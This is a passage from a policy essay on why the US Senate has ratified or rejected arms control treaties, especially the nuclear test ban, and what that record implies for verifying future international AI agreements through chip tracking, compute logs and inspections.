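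Other officials left the question unsettled. Vice President JD Vance said the arsenal worked but sometimes needed testing to make sure it did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would work with the Energy Department on resuming tests. The energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

Trump also used the limits of monitoring to defend his announcement. In a CBS interview broadcast on 2 November 2025, he said that Russia and China tested deep underground, where people would feel only a slight vibration and would not know exactly what was happening. In February 2026 State Department officials were more specific, saying that the 2020 event near Lop Nur was a test that China had used decoupling to hide.

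No seismic network can disprove the claim that a country is carrying out tests too small to detect. More sensitive monitoring may even have helped the accusers in the Lop Nur case, because with an older network officials might have had no public seismic evidence.

The possibility that a rival might be testing in secret does not by itself give the United States a reason to test. American explosions would not make foreign ones easier to identify, and the National Research Council thought the United States could respond without testing to whatever a rival would likely gain from small secret tests. In *Experts*, a Defense News article, Losey (2025) reported that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would let them catch up with American knowledge. The argument for testing is stronger for those who believe, as Robinson and Kyl did, that American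 warheads already need it.

By October 2026 the United States had still not resumed nuclear test explosions. On 30 September the agency in charge of American warheads set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Trevithick linked the experiment to the accusations against China. The administration was therefore improving its ability to monitor a test ban while threatening to abandon its own restraint on testing.

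The United States was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). If those visits included test sites, they might address some suspicions that distant sensors cannot. Shalikashvili had suggested in 2001 that countries could send observers to each other's sites or put neutron detectors in the tunnels. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association recalled that campaigners proposed similar measures in 2005 and that some governments dismissed them as premature.

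The treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so approval would require votes from both parties. The Senate also cannot force a president to complete ratification, and Trump's administration has rejected the treaty since 2018.

### What the missing second vote hides

Better monitoring was not enough to get the treaty ratified. Warhead maintenance improved at the same time, so senators had better answers to both of their main technical concerns. Even with both improvements and 60 Senate seats on his side, Obama did not get the treaty to a vote.

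But the record cannot show how many senators better monitoring might have persuaded, because presidents avoid seeking votes they expect to lose. If the evidence had raised support from 48 senators to 60, Obama would still have been seven votes short and might still not have sought a vote, leaving the public record much as it is now.

The small number of senators who changed sides is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the senators who voted in 1999 have left, and their successors had no earlier vote to reverse. A new senator persuaded by the monitoring data could support the treaty without anyone noticing a change. But a large group of persuaded Republicans would probably have attracted attention in 2009, when the White House was looking for just seven.

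Both Academies reviews spent a year or more in clearance and appeared when the chance of a vote had faded, which makes this a less fair test of the research. The first came out under a president who opposed the treaty, and the second after Democrats had lost most of their advantage in the Senate. Earlier publication would not have removed the party divide, but it would have given Kerry and other supporters an independent answer to Kyl while they were still looking for votes.

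The monitoring system's success may also have reduced the pressure to ratify. The United States already receives IMS data, has its own intelligence and can negotiate site visits with China. The main verification tool it would gain if the treaty entered into force is the right to request on-site inspections. Senators would have to approve the treaty before they could see how well these inspections work.

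## Whether other arms treaties needed strong verification to pass the Senate

Obama won Senate approval for one arms treaty, New START, in December 2010. It included on-site inspections, and 26 senators voted against it. In 2003 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for another treaty that cut the same kind of weapons, although it had no inspections of its own. If senators always insisted on strong verification, the 2003 treaty should have met more opposition than New START.

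| Treaty and year of vote | Verification provisions | Senate vote | President's party at the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | None; each side relied on its own sensors | 80–19 | Democratic |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1974 | None; a party can complain to the UN Security Council | 90–0 | Republican |
| Intermediate Nuclear Forces, 1988 | Data exchange, on-site inspections, permanent monitors at one missile plant in each country | 93–5 | Republican |
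| Threshold Test Ban, 1990 | On-site measurement of larger tests, inspections, data exchange | 98–0 | Republican |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Declarations, routine inspections of chemical plants, short-notice inspections on request | 74–26 | Democratic |
| Test ban treaty (CTBT), 1999 | International Monitoring System, on-site inspections with council approval | 48–51 | Democratic |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | None of its own; relied on inspections under START I | 95–0 | Republican |
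| New START, 2010 | Data exchange, on-site inspections | 71–26 | Democratic |

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists most of these votes. Its table gives the Moscow Treaty vote as 94–0 in 2002, but its text correctly gives 95–0 in March 2003.

The 1963 treaty had no verification provisions, but it was easy to verify because it left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could largely monitor from a distance with its own equipment. The Senate's vote for it is therefore weak evidence that senators will accept a treaty they cannot verify.

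The Biological Weapons Convention is better evidence that the Senate would approve a treaty without strong verification. A laboratory can grow dangerous germs in rooms that look like part of a vaccine plant, and distant sensors would not detect them. Senators approved the treaty unanimously anyway. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up nothing it still wanted by joining. The Soviet Union went on to run a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty.

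The Moscow Treaty committed the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by the end of 2012. It relied on START I inspections, which expired in December 2009, three years before that deadline. President Bush's officials argued that good relations with Russia were reason enough for confidence. John Kerry called the agreement "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered" and proposed stronger verification. The Senate defeated his proposal 50 to 45, then approved the treaty with no votes against.

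Arms treaties therefore do not always need strong verification to pass the Senate, but they may need it when they restrict something the United States values and senators distrust the other side. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence for this narrower claim.

### The treaty that waited 16 years

On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty with a limit of 150 kilotons. A Soviet participant recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that negotiators had drafted it in about three weeks and left the limit blank.

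Fred Iklé's arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Van Der Vink and Paine report that seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor any of the three limits. They think 150 was chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work.

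#### The dispute over Soviet yields

Detecting such large explosions was easy, but telling 150 kilotons from 200 was not. American analysts used a formula of this kind:

magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield) + bias correction

A and B came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. Waves from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakened less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. The bias correction was supposed to allow for this. A 1965 American test in Alaska had already shown how large the error could be, when the uncorrected Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

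After the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Van Der Vink and Paine calculated that with the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error could explain. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the accusations to a failure to allow for geology. The Heritage Foundation was more suspicious, arguing in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that after Washington halved its estimates, the Soviets nearly doubled the size of their tests within a year.

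Random error caused a second argument. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a country that set off a 300-kiloton explosion had at most a 1 in 40 chance that it would be measured at 150 or less, and the same chance that it would be measured at 600 or more.

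Analysts could also reduce the random error by combining different types of seismic wave. If each of n independent methods is accurate to within a factor of two, together they are accurate to within:

2^(1/√n)

Combining three methods reduces the factor to about 1.5, which narrows the range for a 150-kiloton test to between 100 and 225 kilotons. But this does not remove the bias. To do that, analysts needed recordings of Soviet tests with known yields, and the treaty provided for exchanging such data only after ratification.

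#### The joint experiment

President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would use a vote on this smaller treaty to obstruct the complete ban. Ronald Reagan refused to ratify the treaty without better verification. He wanted to use CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

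The Reagan administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, supported the case for CORRTEX by arguing that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough for effective verification. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations could do about as well. CORRTEX requires the host country to announce a test and let visitors drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests.

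In May 1988 the two governments agreed to try out the methods on one explosion in each country. Soviet scientists took part in a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists took part in one in Kazakhstan that September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together.

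The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. Their CORRTEX cables reportedly measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured it at 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The excess over the limit was within CORRTEX's stated margin of error, so it did not prove a violation, but American officials had been treating similar uncertainty about Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

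A new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed on-site measurement of tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons and inspections of those above 35 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none on 25 September 1990.

#### Did better verification win the vote?

Paul Robinson, who led the American negotiators from 1988, believes the vote was unanimous because both sides had developed strong verification and knew how it worked (Robinson and colleagues). The order of events supports him. Reagan said what verification he wanted, the negotiators obtained it, and the Senate approved the treaty. The verification work also answered some senators' doubts in the 1980s about how large Soviet tests were.

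Van Der Vink and Paine argue that the delay was mainly political. Nixon and Ford had considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough, because any gain from an occasional oversized test would be small and a series of them would be noticed. Reagan rejected that standard. His White House also turned down a 1987 proposal from members of Congress for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there.

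Frank Gaffney had worked on nuclear policy in Reagan's Defense Department. In 1988 he wrote that officials who opposed further limits on testing saw CORRTEX's shortcomings as advantages, because time spent on it would help delay a complete ban.

By 1990, the treaty also required the United States to give up very little. Both countries said they had kept to the limit since 1976, and together they had carried out about 500 tests in that time. More accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads, and the Cold War was ending. The Bush administration reassured supporters of testing by saying it would not consider further limits until it had gained experience with this one.

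Even if some officials demanded better verification in order to stall, meeting the demand removed their public reason for refusing to ratify, so the work on verification probably helped the treaty pass. But access to Soviet territory, which became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, contributed more to the breakthrough than better seismology did.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban compared

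Much the same Senate voted on the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and the test ban in 1999, under the same president. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) compares the two cases and concludes that presidential leadership made the greatest difference.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Test ban treaty, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats in the Senate | 45 | 45 |
| Origin | Negotiated under Reagan and Bush, signed by Bush | Negotiated and signed under Clinton |
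| What the United States gave up | Little; American law already required it to destroy its chemical weapons | The freedom to test its warheads |
| Industry | Chemical manufacturers lobbied for approval | No industry lobby |
| Clinton's campaign | Began months before the vote | Began nine days before the vote |
| Conditions | 28, after months of negotiation | Six safeguards announced in 1995 |
| Richard Lugar | Helped to win over undecided senators | Voted no |
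| Trent Lott | Announced his support on the day of the vote | Voted no |
| If the Senate refused | The treaty would take effect five days later without the United States | The treaty could not take effect |
| Republicans in favour | 29 | 4 |

Several factors that might seem to explain the different results were present both times. Jesse Helms held up both treaties to win concessions on other matters, and polls found strong public support for both. Retired military leaders endorsed the chemical treaty, and the Arms Control Association reports that current and former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs joined Clinton at a White House event for the test ban. Gaffney, who by then ran the Center for Security Policy, a conservative think tank, helped the opponents of both treaties.

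Opponents also attacked the verification of both treaties. Gaffney's group called the chemical treaty "unverifiable, inadequate, and expensive", and Helms said he wanted high confidence that it could be verified. A country can make nerve agents in a plant that resembles a pesticide factory, and doing so produces nothing like the seismic waves of a nuclear test. But the chemical treaty had stronger inspection rules, which was one reason Lugar preferred it. A senator could reasonably have thought either treaty was easier to verify than the other.

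#### The first attempt in 1996

The chemical weapons treaty had nearly failed too. Clinton's advisers expected an easy vote in 1996 and campaigned little for it. Then Robert Dole, the Republican candidate for president, wrote to Lott expressing doubts, and moderate Republicans began to withdraw their support. In September, shortly before the vote was due, the administration asked the Senate to postpone it.

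The administration worked much harder after the election. Clinton promoted the treaty in his State of the Union address, and his officials recruited former Republican officeholders and retired commanders to speak for it. Supporters commissioned a poll that made some Republicans worry that their party would seem to favor poison gas. Chemical companies would face trade penalties if the United States did not join. Dole changed his mind and endorsed the treaty.

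Negotiators drafted 33 conditions and agreed on 28 of them, according to the Congressional Record. The resolution that passed included those 28. Clinton (1997) said in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that it covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Not all of the conditions strengthened verification; one barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad.

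On the day of the vote, Clinton also promised Lott in writing that the United States would withdraw if the treaty caused chemical weapons to spread. The Independent reported that this letter won Lott over. Clinton's safeguards for the test ban included a similar readiness to withdraw, but this did not persuade Lott in 1999. He may have already been willing to accept the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and needed a public reason to support it, but not have wanted a reason to support the test ban in 1999.

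#### What the comparison can prove

The two fights differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference decided the result. Bower's emphasis on leadership fits the chemical treaty's recovery between 1996 and 1997. But a better campaign might not have saved the test ban, because its opponents objected to giving up nuclear testing, whereas the military had little use for chemical weapons.

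The test ban's defeat in 1999 doesn't prove that strong verification is not enough to get a treaty ratified, because senators disputed whether the monitoring was adequate. The Threshold treaty doesn't prove it either. Nixon and Ford thought existing seismology was good enough, and ratification still took 16 years, but senators who distrusted the monitoring in 1999 could just as easily say it had been inadequate in 1974.

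The two attempts to pass the chemical treaty avoid this problem. Its verification provisions did not change between September 1996, when the treaty lacked the votes to pass, and April 1997, when 74 senators approved it. The strength of those provisions therefore did not determine the outcome by itself, though it could still have affected how much persuasion and bargaining the treaty needed.

### Why Republican presidents find approval easier

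Kreps and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why some presidents have to bargain harder than others. The model includes a president who knows whether a treaty is safe, an ordinary senator who does not know but casts the deciding vote, and an expert senator who does know and can endorse the treaty. A safe treaty is one the other country will keep. Good verification is one of several things that can make a treaty safe.

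Each of these people weighs military strength against everything else the country could spend its resources on:

value = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

Here m is the share of resources the United States spends on its military and f is the share its rival spends. The number g measures how much a person cares about military advantage, and is higher for hawks than for doves.

Suppose m is 0.2 and f is 0.1. A hawk with a g of 0.9 wants to keep American spending at its current level and would want to cut it only if the rival did too. A dove with a g of 0.4 would want to halve it whatever the rival did. When the hawk signs a treaty, the ordinary senator can infer that the rival is likely to comply. The senator can infer much less from the dove's signature, because the dove might have signed even if the rival were unlikely to comply.

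A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the endorsement of a hawkish expert, usually in exchange for more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra spending the "ratification premium". Their model also implies that better monitoring may win few votes if the only people vouching for it are ones whom sceptical senators expect to support any treaty. In 1999 Lugar and John Warner could have vouched for the test ban to other Republicans, but both opposed it.

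#### The voting record

The researchers list 15 major agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine of them, and the Senate approved all nine, never with more than six votes against. Democrats signed six, and the Senate approved four of them. It rejected the test ban, and Carter gave up on SALT II.

Kreps and colleagues say the difference in success rates is not statistically significant. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 15 agreements, both would have landed on Democratic ones about one time in seven:

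6/15 × 5/14 = 1/7

The difference in margins is clearer. The Senate approved the Democrats' 1967 treaty on outer space unanimously, but their other treaties that came to a vote each drew between 15 and 51 votes against. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is not on the list, was signed under a Republican president, and a Democratic president asked the Senate to approve it. Twenty-six senators voted against it, so its Republican origins did not guarantee Republican support.

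#### Two pairs of treaties

Kreps and colleagues compare similar treaties under presidents of different parties to see how the bargaining worked. Nixon's 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union, which limited missiles and missile defences, each passed the Senate by 88 to 2. Few senators worried about verification. The military leadership wanted new submarines and bombers in return for its support, but Nixon's team had intended to build them anyway.

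Carter needed a hawk to vouch for SALT II, the follow-up treaty, and turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat. Nunn had some concerns about verification but cared more about the defence budget. He wanted it to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter agreed to about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the treaty's chances of ratification.

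The second pair is the Moscow Treaty and New START. New START had its own inspections, yet Obama had to work much harder to get it approved than Bush did for the Moscow Treaty. He promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, then raised the figure to $85 billion over ten years. Much of this was meant to win over the Republican senator Jon Kyl, who still withdrew his support in November 2010. Obama won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and about a third of the Republicans who voted were in favour of the treaty.

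The comparison is imperfect. Relations with Russia had worsened after it invaded Georgia in 2008, and senators in 2003 knew that the START I inspections would continue for several more years. Party loyalty could also explain much of the pattern. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator.

#### What a president could offer for a test ban

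In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the Limited Test Ban conditional on four safeguards, only one of which concerned monitoring. They wanted an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better monitoring. The Congressional Research Service says President Kennedy's promise to provide these was instrumental in winning Senate approval.

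Clinton's safeguards followed the same pattern but could not include the first promise, continued underground testing, because the new treaty banned it. He offered stockpile stewardship instead. His secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, told senators that the weapons laboratories would receive $45 billion over ten years. Three former senior officials, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, questioned whether the funding would last and said it was too early to judge whether the programme could replace testing.

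### The treaties that never reach a vote

The Senate's voting record on treaties is misleading because presidents, including Obama, have avoided votes they expected to lose. Carter withdrew SALT II, and Clinton pulled back the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996. Presidents can also make executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Bower quotes figures from the political scientist John Ruggie that show how rarely the Senate votes a treaty down. Between 1993 and 2000, presidents sent the Senate 40 treaties that were open to countries worldwide, and by the end of 2002 it had approved 31. Ruggie describes the other nine as rejected outright, but the test ban was the only one senators had defeated in a vote.

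Presidents' choices about which treaties to submit can hide a real effect of verification. Suppose that eight of ten treaties with strong verification could pass the Senate, but only three of ten with weak verification could. If presidents judge the Senate correctly and submit only those 11, all of them will pass. Verification will then appear to make no difference in the voting record, although it raised a treaty's chances from 30 to 80 per cent.

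The treaties that passed without verification provisions may be the ones that needed them least. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons the United States had already renounced, and the Moscow Treaty came when relations with Russia were good. Their passage does not mean the Senate would approve an unverifiable ban on something it considered vital.

Most treaties that seem likely to fail never reach a roll call vote, so there are few votes to compare with the Senate's 1999 vote on the test ban treaty. That vote was a partial exception because a few Republicans blocked the delay that Clinton wanted.

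## What the case implies for AI verification research

Researchers who want governments to limit dangerous AI often look to nuclear arms control for lessons. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how states had verified three kinds of nuclear agreement, including test bans. Others had compared AI with nuclear weapons, but Baker knew of no earlier comparison that looked closely at verification. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no greater than ones that states had already managed.

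Baker calls a difficulty manageable if states have adopted a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or worse one and the system worked. By that standard the International Monitoring System is a success, because it has had no known major failure. But the test ban treaty it was built to verify is not in force, as Baker acknowledges in a footnote. States can therefore solve a verification problem and still not get the agreement. Baker does not examine the other reasons negotiations might fail.

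### What an agreement might limit

Companies create an AI model by training it on huge amounts of data, often for months, using thousands of specialised chips in data centres. An agreement could limit the chips, the training or the uses of the finished model. It might require states to declare where their AI chips are, or ban training runs above a certain amount of computation. Baker's example was a rule that training must stop once a model's hacking ability reaches a set level. Other rules might require safety tests before a company releases a model widely, or restrict models built for military use.

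*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND Corporation, divides verification into four tasks: confirming that a declared model came from the declared data and code, confirming that it meets the agreed rules, accounting for the computing time at known data centres, and making sure that there are no hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so doing the other three well would not make up for it.

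### How inspectors could check

The simplest approach is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, checking the chips against a register and installing cameras so that nobody can move them unnoticed. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. How quickly a chip responds to signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, but a spy who extracted the chip's secret key could make another chip impersonate it.

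Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a log of its work to help inspectors rule out a banned training run. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the logged work on computers both sides trust, and check that the chip time not accounted for in the log is too short for a violation. An agreement could also restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but slow links to the outside, so it could run a model that answers users' questions but couldn't take part efficiently in a much larger training run.

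Governments and companies will not want inspectors to copy their models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Oxford University programme, suggests a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Each developer would first hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The centre could later confirm that it had received the same file, then test the file without showing it to the other side.

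People can also reveal violations. A large AI project needs many staff, and some of them might talk to inspectors, report wrongdoing or pass information to a foreign intelligence service.

| Method | Main weakness | How ready the researchers think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Governments must let inspectors in | Technically possible now |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
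| Monitoring devices added beside chips or to networks | A state may tamper with them | Several months to about three years of work |
| New security features inside chips | Rivals may suspect hidden functions | Several years, including time to replace old chips |
| Repeating work in a shared data centre | Both sides must trust the building and its equipment | Needs a design that can withstand a determined government |

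Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues thought nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They were much less hopeful about verification for AI-enabled weapons, because armies would have to let rivals examine equipment they rely on in war.

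These judgments date from 2024 and 2025. If they still hold, AI verification is closer to the seismologists' first plan of 1978 than to the network senators argued about in 1999. But official interest has come quickly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) recommended trusted and confidential checks to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) tools to see which might suit AI.

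### Are missing methods the main obstacle?

None of these researchers quite claims that governments would limit AI once they could check on one another, which would make verification research the priority. Baker wrote that verification was "far from the only issue", though it could be an especially hard one. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues studied five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and arms exports, and concluded that effective verification "will likely be a necessary foundation for any international agreement" on AI.

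Harack and colleagues argue from history that verification can decide whether a deal is possible. They say states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after working out how to verify it, which took decades. They also credit new ways of checking missiles with helping to produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

The test ban partly supports the view that a lack of verification methods holds back agreements, since disputes over checking helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. But a lack of methods cannot explain why the United States did not ratify the later comprehensive ban as the monitoring network grew, or why Russia revoked its ratification.

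The missile treaty is also weaker evidence than it seems, because verification methods and access improved at the same time. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years before the treaty and was opening Soviet territory to foreign experts.

Harack and colleagues recognise that states sometimes accept a treaty they cannot verify. The great powers did so with biological weapons, partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments are unlikely to do the same with AI if they expect it to bring a large military or economic advantage. The more valuable they think AI is, the more certainty they will want before limiting it, and the less they will want to limit it at all. Better verification can help provide that certainty, but it cannot make governments more willing to give up the advantage.

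### Is political will the main obstacle?

The opposite view is that governments could find ways to check an agreement if they wanted one badly enough. Harack and colleagues write that "political will is required" for their hopeful forecasts to come true, and that without it most AI computing will remain unverifiable. Scher and Thiergart assume that political will exists. They imagine a worldwide reaction like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and argue that governments reacting this way could make up for missing technology by letting inspectors into data centres.

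Something like this happened in 1988, when political change in Moscow let American scientists measure a Soviet test on site after years of dispute over remote estimates.

But political will did not always overcome disputes about verification. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as evidence that a scare can push rivals into quick cooperation. The 1963 test ban followed within a year, but Kennedy and Khrushchev still could not agree on inspections for underground tests. Scher and Thiergart are right to add that political will "is not sufficient for coordination", since each side may still fear that the other will cheat.

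"Political will" is also vague about who must have it. Clinton and Obama both wanted the test ban treaty, but a minority of senators could block it. If every failure counts as proof that will was missing, the claim can never be proved wrong. To make it useful, researchers have to identify the people who can block an agreement and find out what they want before the vote.

### Building methods before governments want them

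Baker advised starting with an incomplete verification system whose gaps states could close quickly "if and when the political will arises". The strongest nuclear systems had all grown out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, inspected only research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities. Baker and colleagues similarly argue for starting now, because they think research will determine whether governments one day find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

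The test ban supports this claim better than the other two, because the Group of Scientific Experts had tried out much of the seismic system before governments decided to negotiate.

The system's biggest gap is on-site inspection, and no group of willing countries can close it before the treaty enters into force. Baker's plan needs to avoid this kind of problem.

Early work on verification can also reduce the pressure for an agreement, as the monitoring network may have done in the United States. Research can become a reason to wait, as some Reagan officials hoped their work on measuring yields would. An AI company or government that wanted no limits could support verification research for years and keep saying that the methods were not ready.

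### Where the comparison holds

Governments would have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate, as they did with nuclear tests. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long, but a sceptical senator might insist on catching every banned run. Harack and colleagues treat the required certainty as a political choice, and quote George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, telling the Senate in 1988 that no verification is 100 per cent certain.

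Judging which violations matter is harder for AI than for nuclear tests. The National Research Council could list what a state might learn from an explosion of 100 tons or 10 kilotons. AI researchers have no settled equivalent for training runs. Scher and Thiergart use the amount of computation as a rough sign of danger because they do not know how to classify future models as safe or dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that even a perfectly verified technical rule may fail to achieve its purpose.

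Critics could also keep pressing for a lower threshold. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of their use. The unexplained remainder is:

100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 chips

Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as using thousands of chips for several months, so a violation at this one site could fall within a 2 per cent error. An opponent could demand 99 per cent accuracy, and then 99.9 per cent.

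With AI, the critics would sometimes be right. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the requirement halved every year, a training run that needs 8,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years:

8,000 × (1/2)³ = 1,000

A limit in an AI agreement could be low enough when states sign but soon become too high. Nuclear negotiators didn't have this problem, because a kiloton meant the same explosive yield in 1999 as in 1963.

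A proven violation also needs a response, and the three main studies of AI verification leave that subject largely to others. Wasil and colleagues describe what has happened under other agreements. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and negotiators took until 2015 to reach a deal. Syria lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention after it used chemical weapons. Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what happens after a violation is detected, and his question applies to hidden training runs as well as hidden nuclear tests.

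### Where the comparison fails

A large nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth that foreign stations can record without the testing country's permission. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Satellite images may show a big data centre and its power supply, but not whether its chips are training a banned model or serving customers. Developers can also split one training run among several sites. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on AI computing without the cooperation of the country they are checking.

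AI verification is harder to prepare in advance than test-ban verification was. Seismologists could practise on earthquakes, which governments had little reason to hide. AI researchers need access to data centres that hold trade secrets and perhaps military secrets, so they need some political support before they can show that their methods work.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran all the nuclear tests. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect company secrets. But companies can also help, as American chemical manufacturers did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible incentive for chipmakers to help with AI verification. If the United States could verify how foreign customers use its chips, it might replace some export bans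 with narrower rules and let chipmakers sell more.

AI technology also changes faster than seismic monitoring did. The seismologists' basic method still worked after 20 years of preparation, even though their telex links had become obsolete. A monitoring device designed for today's AI chips may not suit the next generation. Procedures for inspecting a site or protecting a whistleblower will probably last longer.

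An AI agreement might not need a vote in the US Senate, because a president could make it an executive agreement or a political declaration. But later presidents can easily abandon such deals. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 Iran agreement to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA reports had found Iran in compliance. Some critics still feared secret nuclear work, which is a concern about verification. But Trump's administration also objected that the deal did not limit Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts, and better inspections could not have resolved those objections.

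### AI diplomacy in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He also said AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as saying "globalist" instead of "robust", which would mean he was opposing international rules in particular. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) attributes the "robust" version to White House pool reports and notes that he named no specific rule.

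In either version, Trump objected to limits on AI development, not to the quality of the methods for checking them. In that respect he resembles the senators who in 1999 worried mainly about American warheads.

At the same meetings, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His call does not show whether China would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. In the test ban talks, China supported a ban but wanted inspections to be harder to start.

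Business Standard reported that only days before Trump spoke, his Commerce Department issued a rule to stop China from using American-designed chips through data centres in five other countries. Enforcing the rule could require the United States to learn more about where chips go and who uses them. An AI agreement would need the same knowledge, although the rule is meant to hold back a rival.

Britain is trying to bring the two sides together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the British prime minister wanted to act as an honest broker when his country leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

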